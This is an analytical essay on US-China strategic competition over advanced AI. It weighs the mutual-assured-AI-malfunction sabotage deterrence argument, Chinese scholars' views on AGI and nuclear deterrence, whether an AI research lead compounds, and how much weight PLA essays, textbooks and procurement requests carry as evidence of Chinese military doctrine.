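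Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a more dramatic comparison to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. Neither example is very close, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and smallpox and many thousands of local allies helped the Spanish.

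### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They accept the four steps as a real danger, and conclude that a state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the effort before the last step. It could start with spying and hidden interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Knowing this, each state should hold back. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

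*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead permanent.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it is certain of an attack, but a state that plans sabotage has to act before its rival's AI is finished, relying on what its spies can learn about a hidden project. It may start a war over a failed experiment if it acts too early, or wait until the sabotage will no longer work.

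Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States leads and breaks the argument into three claims, each with a probability. The first is that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent). The second is that, if so, China will use sabotage to delay the American work by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). The probability that all three hold is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but the forecast depends heavily on the first claim. If its probability were 30 percent, the total would fall to about 11 percent.

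Fear of losing could also make states hurry. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI so that the other cannot launch first. A state that believes coming second would be fatal might either sabotage its rival or rush its own AGI. It would presumably rush unless it thought sabotage could reliably stop the rival.

The United States might also sabotage a Chinese AGI programme. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advises preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper, is the former White House official whose talk of strikes on Chinese data centres led the commentator Hu Xijin to threaten missile strikes. Hu does not speak for the government, but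 his reply is some evidence against Delaney's third claim, that the threatened state will back down.

### Chinese views of the danger

Qi Haotian of Peking University comes closest among Chinese scholars to accepting the last step. In an essay for the Tsinghua University collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi writes that AI-enabled reconnaissance and strike weapons make it more likely that the stronger side could find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. Removing the other side's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, becomes "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

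Qi also thinks the rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two states that only want to be safe frighten each other into arming. In Qi's view, both China and the United States hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, and a country could "win the race but lose security".

Qi's argument is close to the Western one but does not need AGI, because better sensors and faster targeting could threaten nuclear forces without it. Qi proposes pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and better communication in a crisis, and does not mention sabotage. Rong and Hu also feared that AGI would reward a first strike, but they expected many countries to have it, so none would have a monopoly.

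Other Chinese writers are more worried about American policy than about superintelligence. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha, opens by describing almost a decade of American efforts to limit Chinese technology. They began with restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei, and by August 2026 the Trump administration had reportedly considered banning Chinese large models. Xiao Qian, who helps run Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is milder. In an essay in the same collection as Qi's, Xiao argues that Washington's talk of winning the AI race leaves less room for cooperation, and that governments should not treat every question about AI as one of "technological containment".

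Both texts object to how Washington uses the fear of AI, but neither claims that Americans invented the danger as an excuse. Xiao takes the risk of losing control over AI seriously and reports that experts from both countries share the worry. American chip controls do not show who is right about Washington's motive, because a government would restrict chips whether it sincerely believed AI could give a decisive advantage or only wanted to protect its companies.

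### Di Dongsheng on customers and data

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University who often meets Chinese officials, doubts that there is a decisive breakthrough to win. Di's September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, compares the American approach to a Daoist's search for immortality. Di writes that Americans hope a general model will suddenly reach enlightenment and become godlike, and fear that China might get there first. This moment, which they call the singularity (奇点), "may never arrive", Di argues, because AI may keep getting closer to the goal without reaching it.

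Di compares Chinese AI, by contrast, to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. Companies use it in mines, ports, hospitals and "even battlefields", and rely on revenue from customers. Di visited a robotics firm whose automated laboratories test proteins around the clock, and was most impressed by its café, where two robot arms can make a thousand drinks a day.

Di expects the long contest to depend on data and cash flow. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di argues that the country whose AI collects their data and earns money from them will improve its AI faster. Di therefore recommends that China use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to win these markets, even at a loss. The products would include driverless cars, medical diagnosis and military operational systems. Free, open models would draw foreign developers to China's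 side and spoil American hopes of a monopoly. Di likens this to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside.

In this argument too, the lead grows by itself, but through customers rather than automated researchers. Some of its steps are weak. A hospital in Kenya that downloads an open Chinese model and runs it on its own computers sends no data back to China and may pay nothing. Di praises Chinese companies for earning their own money, yet wants the state to help them sell below cost. China could still gain from selling chips, equipment and services to go with the free models, and from foreign armies that come to depend on its systems.

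The bigger risk is that Di is wrong about the speed of progress. If AI improves gradually, a strong position in the daily lives of six billion people could be worth more than a model that is three months ahead. But those customers will probably not matter much if one country's AI begins to do a decade of research in a year.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University takes a more cautious view in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. Lu contrasts an American path that concentrates resources on the best model with a Chinese one that treats AGI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. Lu thinks neither is simply better. The American path risks stalling if its favoured method fails, while the Chinese path is hard to coordinate and has no predictable date for a breakthrough. Unlike Di, Lu describes AGI as a strategic asset whose arrival nobody can date.

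### Whether a lead compounds

Bostrom expressed the problem as a simple equation. If *I* is the ability of an AI system, *O* the effort that goes into improving it and *R* the difficulty of improving it further, then

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Once the system does its own research, *O* rises with *I*. If *R* stays the same, the system's ability grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and the system improves at a steady pace. Di's forecast holds only if *R* becomes enormous as AI nears the level of the best experts.

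AI companies already use their models to write code and help with research, so the first step of the Western argument may have begun. If this leads to a large and lasting speed-up in their work, Di's forecast will look much less likely.

How much a speed-up matters depends on how much progress the leader makes during a rival's delay. The table shows the progress a leader makes in three months, measured by how long it would have taken at the old pace of research.

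| How much AI speeds up the leader's research | Progress in a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 10 times (Aschenbrenner's decade in a year) | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | 25 years |

Only the last row shows a gap close to the one Aschenbrenner saw in the Gulf War. With a doubling, a country three months behind would face the equivalent of a six-month lead, which is uncomfortable but hardly decisive.

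If the follower gets the same boost three months later, it makes the same progress in the same time and stays three months behind. The delay grows only if the follower's boost is smaller. Suppose the leader's research doubles in speed, but the follower has fewer chips, can run fewer automated researchers and speeds up only one and a half times. The follower then needs four months to cover the six months of progress between them, and after that it falls further behind. On this argument, China's shortage of computing power is more worrying for Beijing than the present gap between models.

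The follower might steal the leader's model. Delaney thinks that theft late in the process could prevent a decisive lead, but that a country with too little computing power might still be unable to compete even with the stolen copy.

A lead could also grow through the economy, though more slowly. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a loop in which better AI raises output and its owners reinvest the profits in more AI, until an early lead becomes permanent. Di's loop of customers, data and cash is similar, but Di expects China to benefit.

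### Whether ability becomes power

CNAS argues that even if one country got AGI, this would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Even if it produced a brilliant plan for a new missile, someone would still have to build the missile.

CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Loss of control would hurt the country that had the AGI, and the political effects might too. For example, if AGI put half the country's workforce out of a job, its government might be too occupied with domestic problems to dominate other countries.

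*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, also considers how AI could affect more than weapons, including a state's resources and its ability to understand a changing situation. A country might therefore become dominant by growing richer and better informed over 20 years, without having to defeat another state's nuclear forces.

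Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the "wonder-weapons" AGI might produce may not bring their owner the results it wants, even if no other state can match them. The best historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to August 1949. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and Mao's Communists won most of China. Bostrom also discusses the monopoly and notes that the United States could have tried to keep it by threatening or attacking any country that began to build a bomb, but chose not to.

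The comparison only partly supports the sceptics. The Americans had few bombs in those years, and using them would have meant killing huge numbers of civilians. A leader in AGI might be able to disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone, which would be a much easier decision. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory almost certain from one that also means almost no harm to the winner. With only the first kind, the United States might still leave China alone, because a fight would disrupt trade and might destroy some American cities.

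Cyberattacks are the most likely exception to the argument that the need to build hardware would slow AGI's military effects. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so an AGI that found new ways into a rival's networks could use them within hours. A sudden change in the balance of power is therefore most likely to come through nuclear command systems.

### Whether nuclear forces would survive

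Goldstein and Salib ask whether AGI will break the nuclear deterrence that has kept the superpowers from fighting each other for 70 years. In a 2020 article, Jia and Wang made the most detailed Chinese case that deterrence will last. They wrote before large language models became widely known and argued that the AI of the time could not develop directly into general AI.

They begin with individual units, where AI makes a weapon better at interpreting signals. It also saves time, because an army can copy a trained program at once, whereas the American F-22 fighter took about 15 years to go from first flight to service and a qualified pilot takes about five years to train.

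The next level is the structure that connects the units. A modern force depends on key nodes, such as large radars, command centres and air bases. An aircraft carrier is all three. Jia and Wang don't think a great power's whole force can work like a drone swarm, which can lose many members and keep fighting. Small drones lack the range to replace carriers and airfields, and the electrical power to replace large radars.

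AI speeds up the OODA loop, but Jia and Wang think the result is still informatized war. Both sides' key nodes remain vulnerable, and drones make them easier to hit. Each side could therefore cripple the other, which Jia and Wang expect to make both more careful. But that would happen only if a side hit by a surprise attack could still hit back. Otherwise both would be tempted to strike first, as Rong and Hu feared with AGI.

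They then give three reasons why nuclear forces would survive. AI can only process what sensors detect, so it cannot find a weapon that they miss. Drones with ordinary explosives cannot break a hardened silo, and drones cannot search every mountain tunnel in a large country or every part of the ocean. Drones are also too slow to catch a ballistic missile after its launch phase, so a defender still needs expensive interceptors. AI can help aim these interceptors but cannot make them much more reliable.

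Destroying every weapon is much harder than destroying most of them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If each fires one warhead and the defences stop 80 percent, two warheads still get through, enough to destroy two cities. Even if the chance of destroying each launcher were 99 percent, the attacker would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. Jia and Wang cite an estimate of 290 Chinese warheads in 2019. China's arsenal has since roughly doubled, which makes it harder to destroy completely.

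The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others. A flaw in a shared command network could disable all 100 together, so their number would be no protection. Modern War Institute describes a possible AI "wonder weapon" that would get past cyber defences and shut down command systems. Jia and Wang hardly discuss it. Delaney replies that a country can keep its nuclear command network physically separate from others, and thinks an attack would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

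The physical limits may also be looser than Jia and Wang suggest. Suppose AGI designed a sensor that could detect any submarine within ten kilometres. Covering the whole Pacific would take more than half a million sensors, but Chinese missile submarines probably spend much of their time in the South China Sea, where about 11,000 would be enough if China did not prevent their deployment. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough AI lead could let a superpower disarm a rival in a first strike. Nobody can rule this out if AI becomes far more capable than people, and Jia and Wang themselves end by warning that AI may advance in sudden leaps.

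Deterrence can also weaken before anyone has such a machine. Jia and Wang argue that a state with a safe second strike has no need to launch its missiles on warning alone. Qi fears that the weaker side will stop believing its second strike is safe. If Chinese leaders thought there was even a 10 percent chance that the United States could disarm them, they might build more missiles and plan to fire them sooner, whether or not it actually could.

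### Whether China expects to be disempowered

MAIM depends on Chinese leaders believing that an American superintelligence would leave China almost powerless. Delaney defines this strictly, as either the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that China "would not sit idle" in such a situation.

The Chinese scholars discussed here do not describe the future in these terms. Di thinks the idea of superintelligence may be a consolation for American companies that are losing to Chinese ones. Lu sees two reasonable paths to AGI, and Jia and Wang expect nuclear deterrence to hold. Qi fears that AI could weaken second-strike capability, but treats this as a danger that both countries share and should manage together. None of them suggests China should sabotage American data centres.

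This evidence is limited because a Chinese professor could hardly publish an article predicting the fall of the Party, and no government announces its plans for sabotage. The leadership may also change its mind. Johnson thinks AGI is already central to Beijing's strategy and argues that Beijing sees it as a source of international power as well as a tool for modernising China. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

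Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might notice the threat too late for sabotage to work. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026), the introduction to the English version of Rong and Hu's article, warns that Washington risks needless escalation if it overestimates China's ambitions for AGI, and an unpleasant surprise if it underestimates China's strategic awareness.

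The talks between the two governments are weak evidence of what Beijing expects from AGI. After Xi and Trump met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the name does not show that the two countries agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people. The Chinese statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing described them as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A government that feared for its survival would probably have chosen a different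 phrase, though diplomatic language is a weak guide to private fears.

The talks could still affect how MAIM would work. Former American officials told Chow (2026) that such talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Better information would help a government tell an ordinary research project from a bid for dominance, making it less likely to attack the wrong project, but it would also help a saboteur choose a target.

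The governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Qi had proposed a narrow version in June, in which the two sides would quickly establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. That would work well for accidents but badly under MAIM, because the first stages of sabotage are meant to look like accidents, and a government that had secretly damaged the other's data centre would have to lie when the other side asked about it.

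If Beijing expected an American superintelligence to end China's standing as a great power, it would have a strong reason to demand limits on how far American companies may develop AI, and a way to verify compliance. It may have done so in private, but the two governments announced only an exchange of views and a channel for communicating about incidents.

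## How far speculative writing represents Chinese doctrine

Most Chinese forecasts about AI in war come from officers and scholars writing under their own names. Doctrine, by contrast, consists of the principles that an armed force officially teaches and expects its units to follow. The American military publishes many of its manuals, but the PLA keeps its combat regulations secret, so foreign analysts must infer its doctrine from speeches, textbooks and newspapers.

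### Ranking the texts

Analysts usually judge a Chinese text's authority by who approved it and whose position it states. The table lists the main public texts on military AI, roughly from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | Whose position it gives | Examples on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party documents and Xi's speeches | The Party leadership | Xi's report to the 2017 Party congress; his remarks to the Politburo in July 2026 |
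| Defence white papers | The government | *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) |
| PLA textbooks | The academy that wrote them | *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) |
| Unsigned commentaries in PLA Daily | The newspaper, and so roughly the CMC | Commentaries on carrying out Xi's latest instructions |
| Signed essays in PLA Daily | The author | Rong and Hu on AGI (2025); Sheng, Liang and Song on the three stages (2026) |
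| Journal papers | The author | Zhu Xiaoqian in *China Military Science* (2026) |
| Personal books | The author | Pang Hongliang's *Intelligentized War* (2004) |

Chen Hanghui's 2016 article, the source of the battlefield singularity, belongs with the signed essays.

The order is least certain near the bottom, where an author's rank or institution can matter more than where the work appeared. A major general's paper in a leading journal probably carries more weight than a captain's essay in the newspaper. AMS helps the CMC formulate strategy and doctrine, as Kania points out, so an essay by its researchers is closer to policy than one by a teacher at a regional command college, as Chen was.

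Authoritative texts are also not always candid. Wang and colleagues think that Chinese journalists and opinion writers care more about political correctness than academic writers do, and may leave out weaknesses that embarrass the Party. But in technical journals, PLA researchers openly complain that they lack data on underwater conditions and complex air combat.

PLA Daily belongs to the CMC, and its editors have every reason to keep out ideas the leadership would not tolerate. An idea published there is therefore permissible, and a long run of essays on one subject probably means that the leadership wants officers to think about it.

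Approval of an essay does not mean that the leadership agrees with it or that anyone plans to act on it. The newspaper has printed essays that contradict each other, such as those by Zhang Xicheng and by Sheng, Liang and Song on how long a lead in AI would last, so they cannot all be policy. The editor who published Rong and Hu's article added a less enthusiastic afterword.

### What the most authoritative texts say

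The 2019 white paper said that war was evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". It named AI, quantum information, big data and cloud computing as technologies that armed forces were adopting faster. It also listed technological surprise and a growing technological generation gap among the risks to China's military security, so the fear of a generational gap had official backing by 2019. It did not mention a singularity or AGI.

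*Science of Military Strategy* is a core textbook that teaches senior PLA officers how to plan and conduct a war. China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, by Joel Wuthnow, compares the edition that the National Defense University (NDU) released in August 2020 with the 2017 edition. A team under NDU's deputy commandant, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, coordinated the chapters, and Wuthnow thinks the book reads as one coherent work.

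Wuthnow calls the book teaching material rather than doctrine as such. But he thinks its authors probably had access to secret documents, including the military strategic guidelines. The guidelines serve as China's military strategy, and the CMC has not published them in recent years.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), the US Air Force think tank that translated Chai Shan's essay, ranks the textbook higher. The introduction to CASI's *In Their Own Words 2020 Science of Military Strategy* describes it as "a capstone document" on China's current strategy. Wuthnow's description seems more accurate, because a textbook teaches officers how to think about war but doesn't give units orders. CASI machine-translated the book and warns readers to expect errors, so arguments that depend on its exact wording need the Chinese text.

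The 2020 edition has more on AI than its predecessor. Its postscript cites the shift from informatization to intelligentization as one reason for the revision. Most chapters on the individual services now call for intelligentized capabilities. The navy's chapter, for example, calls for progress on "intelligentized equipment".

But the book still describes informatized wars. It says that "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". It describes the basic form of modern operations, one of the key judgements behind the strategic guidelines, as "multi-domain integrated joint operations". In these operations, forces work closely together on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and also try to influence what people think. AI would help with this, but the concept is mainly about coordination.

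Wuthnow reports no new passage on a singularity or AGI. His short review could have omitted a passing mention in a 452-page book, but he would hardly have left out an official prediction that machines will take over command.

Xi's remarks of 30 July 2026 rank above both the white paper and the textbook. He made them at a Politburo study session, and CSIS treats the topics of these sessions as a sign of the leadership's priorities. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Varma, Xi told the PLA to make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", to develop its network information systems and to "gradually build an intelligent military system". His report to the 2022 Party congress had already called for unmanned, intelligent forces and better network information systems, so the session mostly confirmed an existing direction.

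The agenda also included concerns older than AI. According to Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026), Xi told the Politburo to deepen the fight against corruption in the military and said that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command". Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) puts political guidance first and gives 2027, the PLA's centenary, as the next deadline for its modernization goals.

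None of these accounts mentions a singularity or AGI. The Party usually publishes a summary of a study session instead of a transcript, so Xi may have said more about AI. The press can also make such remarks sound more definite than they were. Varma's headline says Xi told the PLA to "enhance use of AI", and the article explains that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools", but many unmanned aircraft are flown by remote control.

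The word "intelligentization" spread quickly into authoritative texts. Kania found in 2017 that several authoritative AMS texts already alluded to it. Xi used it that October, the idea appeared in the 2019 white paper, and NDU gave it more space in the 2020 textbook. Chen wrote about a singularity in March 2016, but more than ten years later the idea has not appeared in any white paper, Party congress report or known passage of the textbook. The leadership evidently wanted an army that uses AI, but it has shown no public interest in the forecast that such an army will operate faster than its commanders can follow.

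### What PLA authors discuss

Four American studies have examined broader collections of Chinese material.

| Study | Material | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Kania | Plans, press reports and articles by civilian and military authors, plus conversations with PLA academics | Up to November 2017 |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from six Chinese newspapers | October 2017 to December 2020 |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 PLA requests for bids | January 2023 to December 2024 |
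| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries | January 2024 to July 2025 |

Kania was careful not to overstate how far her sources represented the PLA's views. In one footnote, she warned that her use of "the PLA" did not mean its leaders shared a single view. She saw no formal PLA strategy for AI beyond a general emphasis on innovation, and thought that technical officers and commanders probably disagreed. In another footnote, she wrote that the PLA academics she had spoken with knew the concept of intelligentization and some had begun to teach it, but she found no coherent set of ideas on which the PLA agreed.

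A third footnote defines "AI" in her report as narrow AI, so her "battlefield singularity" was not a claim about general AI. The title uses "singularity" without these caveats, which are easy to miss because they are in the notes.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan reached a similar conclusion from a more systematic sample. They searched for articles using the terms "intelligent warfare" or "military intelligentization" and sorted them by theme. They thought the PLA would have to settle the disagreements they found before it could write doctrine, and cautioned that the ideas in the articles might not represent official policy. In 2020, War on the Rocks, an American defence website, described the same debate among PLA officers and called the Chinese military opaque about its AI strategy.

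The search terms may have excluded some dissenting articles. An officer who thought the concept overblown might have written about drones or radar without using either term, and that article would be missing from the sample. The range of opinion in the PLA was probably wider than these 52 articles suggest.

By 2024 PLA authors had become more practical. Wang and colleagues found that PLA Daily was printing one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains. The writers ranged from academics at NDU and NUDT to members of an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which would have a leading part in a war over Taiwan. Logistics was another common subject, and researchers wrote about predicting when lorries would reach a port and when equipment would wear out. Some more adventurous researchers proposed humanoid robots that would carry 3D printers and make spare parts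 on the battlefield.

Wang and colleagues also compared what PLA authors proposed with what units were reported to be doing. Reports from several regions described units using AI to manage supplies. The battlefield singularity depends on speeding up the OODA loop and getting many machines to work together, but in public sources the researchers found only conceptual discussion of both, with no concrete applications or published results.

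The RAND team found little about AI escaping human control, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, all common subjects in Western writing. They suggested that PLA researchers may not be interested in these dangers or may underestimate them, may discuss them only in secret journals, or may leave them to civilian experts.

The choice of journals may also help explain why the team found little about escalation. All 16 are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and they do not include *China Military Science*, where Zhu Xiaoqian argued for automated decisions. A search of American engineering journals would probably not find much about escalation either. The team also looked at newspaper articles, but chose them by keyword and did not read every issue. Rong and Hu's essay on AGI appeared in PLA Daily during the period,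 so AGI was discussed, though rarely.

One exception in the RAND collection shows how a PLA author can raise such dangers safely. Shi Haiming and two colleagues warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons might start an arms race and lower the threshold for military action abroad. Their example was a "hegemonic country", a term Chinese writers commonly use for the United States. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese drone force, but this example let them make the point without criticising the PLA.

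### What the PLA tries to buy

Requests for bids are better evidence of priorities than essays, because an office that requests bids expects to spend money. Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the AI-related requests from a larger set of PLA procurement documents. The model also translated them, and the researchers then read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals.

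The PLA was looking for a wide range of software. One office wanted a program to predict how certain kinds of events would unfold, and others wanted tools for finding American ships and submarines. The PLA also requested programs to make deepfakes and to detect them. Another office wanted software that would score people's reliability partly by the dangerous websites on which they had registered.

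Most budgets in these requests were fairly small, and many projects had to be finished within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was trying out many ideas without expecting all of them to work. They conclude that Beijing is "backing up its words with concrete steps".

This is good evidence that the PLA means what it says about intelligentization in general, but much weaker evidence that it intends machines to run a war. Much of the command software in the requests was meant to help people decide, which fits the official line. One request went further. It was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A small team could not steer that many aircraft by hand, so software would have to do most of the flying, though people could still decide when the aircraft attacked.

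The collection lacks the evidence that would matter most, including secret documents and requests for major weapons systems. Probasco and colleagues also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. Readers can't tell from a request whether anyone delivered a working product or a unit used it. Other researchers will find the results hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the authors withheld the references to them.

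### Treating an essay as policy

Mayer describes the 2020 textbook in more sweeping terms than the passages Wuthnow quotes from it. In Mayer's account, the textbook makes intelligentized warfare "the dominant paradigm of future conflict", while the quoted passages describe informatized wars with some intelligentized features. Mayer also writes that the textbook "opens the door to speculation about AGI" and that AGI is "framed as an extension of intelligentization, not as an ethical dilemma". The source for the claim about framing is a 2024 journal article by a single author, not the textbook.

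Mayer infers from this that Beijing could put immature AGI systems into service earlier than democracies would. Rong and Hu, the PLA authors who have written most fully about AGI, feared immature AGI weapons and letting a machine decide whether people live or die. Their essay is no more official than the article Mayer cites, but a reader who takes one signed text as the PLA's position has no good reason to ignore another that contradicts it.

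Mayer's expectation that the Party will insist on politically reliable AI is more plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal article or report specifically about developing such systems. They suggest the PLA may assume that any AI it uses will be politically reliable.

CSET found in 2020 that Chinese analysts likewise overestimate American military AI. If each country treats the other's most ambitious writing as official planning, both will prepare for forces that may never exist.

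### Dismissing an idea because policy is silent

It is also a mistake to ignore everything except official documents. Doing so in 2004 would have meant dismissing Pang Hongliang's book on intelligentized war, whose general theme Xi later made a goal for the whole PLA.

Official texts can also be badly out of date. When Wuthnow wrote in 2021, the latest edition of *Science of Campaigns*, the PLA's textbook on large operations, dated from 2006. Anyone who relied on it would have known very little about how the PLA expected to use drones or AI in a campaign, even though the PLA had kept thinking about the subject since the book came out.

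Armies also act before they have doctrine. Pollpeter and Kerrigan predicted in 2021 that the PLA would adopt AI while it was still debating how to use it, and the thousands of requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 support this prediction.

Published writing may omit some of the PLA's motives. None of the 52 articles in the CNA survey argued that AI should make up for the "five incapables", the PLA's name for its officers' weaknesses, such as being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions independently. Probasco and colleagues nevertheless think these weaknesses are one reason decision-support software matters so much to the PLA. Their inference is plausible, because an officer would be unwise to write that his superiors need AI to make up for their poor judgment.

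The weight a typical essay deserves depends on how often such ideas become policy. If PLA authors publish 200 new ideas about AI and the PLA adopts ten within a decade, a reader who treats every idea as policy will be wrong about 190 of them, while ignoring them all means missing the ten that were adopted. Nobody knows the real rate. Wang and colleagues leave the question of how often ideas from PLA journals reach units in the field to future research.

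An idea may be gaining acceptance if senior officers repeat it, a textbook includes it, or an office asks companies to build it. The battlefield singularity has shown few of these signs. Foreign planners should take the narrower proposal to let AI command air and missile defence more seriously than Chen's forecast, because Yuan Yun and colleagues made it at AMS and armed forces already automate much of this work. However, no public Chinese document has adopted either idea.

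### Foreign readers and secrecy

Beijing writes some of its texts partly for foreigners. It publishes its defence white papers in both Chinese and English, and they serve to reassure other countries as well as to explain policy. Military parades also have a foreign audience. Before the September 2025 parade, the defence ministry and state media advertised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. One example given by People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, was the use of simulation to rehearse the parade, which provides little evidence of how the PLA would fight.

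Chinese criticism of other countries also needs careful reading. When Google relaxed its limits on military uses of its AI, one of the PLA's official social media accounts criticized the decision and accused the United States of risking "opening Pandora's box". Yet in the two preceding years, PLA offices had been asking companies for AI to help find targets. The criticism shows what Beijing wanted others to think of the United States, but it is weak evidence of how far the PLA would restrain itself.

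PLA Daily's essays are less likely to be deceptive. Wang and colleagues describe the newspaper as a primary way to communicate with the whole PLA, so a false theory of war printed there would mislead Chinese officers as well as American ones. But its editors know that foreigners translate it, and they could easily exaggerate what a drone can do or leave out an exercise that went badly.

Secrecy is harder to allow for, because a secret document could contradict almost anything published. Analysts can ask what outsiders would see if a suspected policy existed. If the PLA had decided to let machines run air defence without human approval, thousands of soldiers would have to train for it. Some trace would probably appear in training reports or requests for bids, though the PLA might hide the details. A secret study of AGI by a few strategists might leave no trace. Public silence is therefore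 moderately good evidence against a large change in how the PLA fights, but very weak evidence about what its leaders privately think of AGI.
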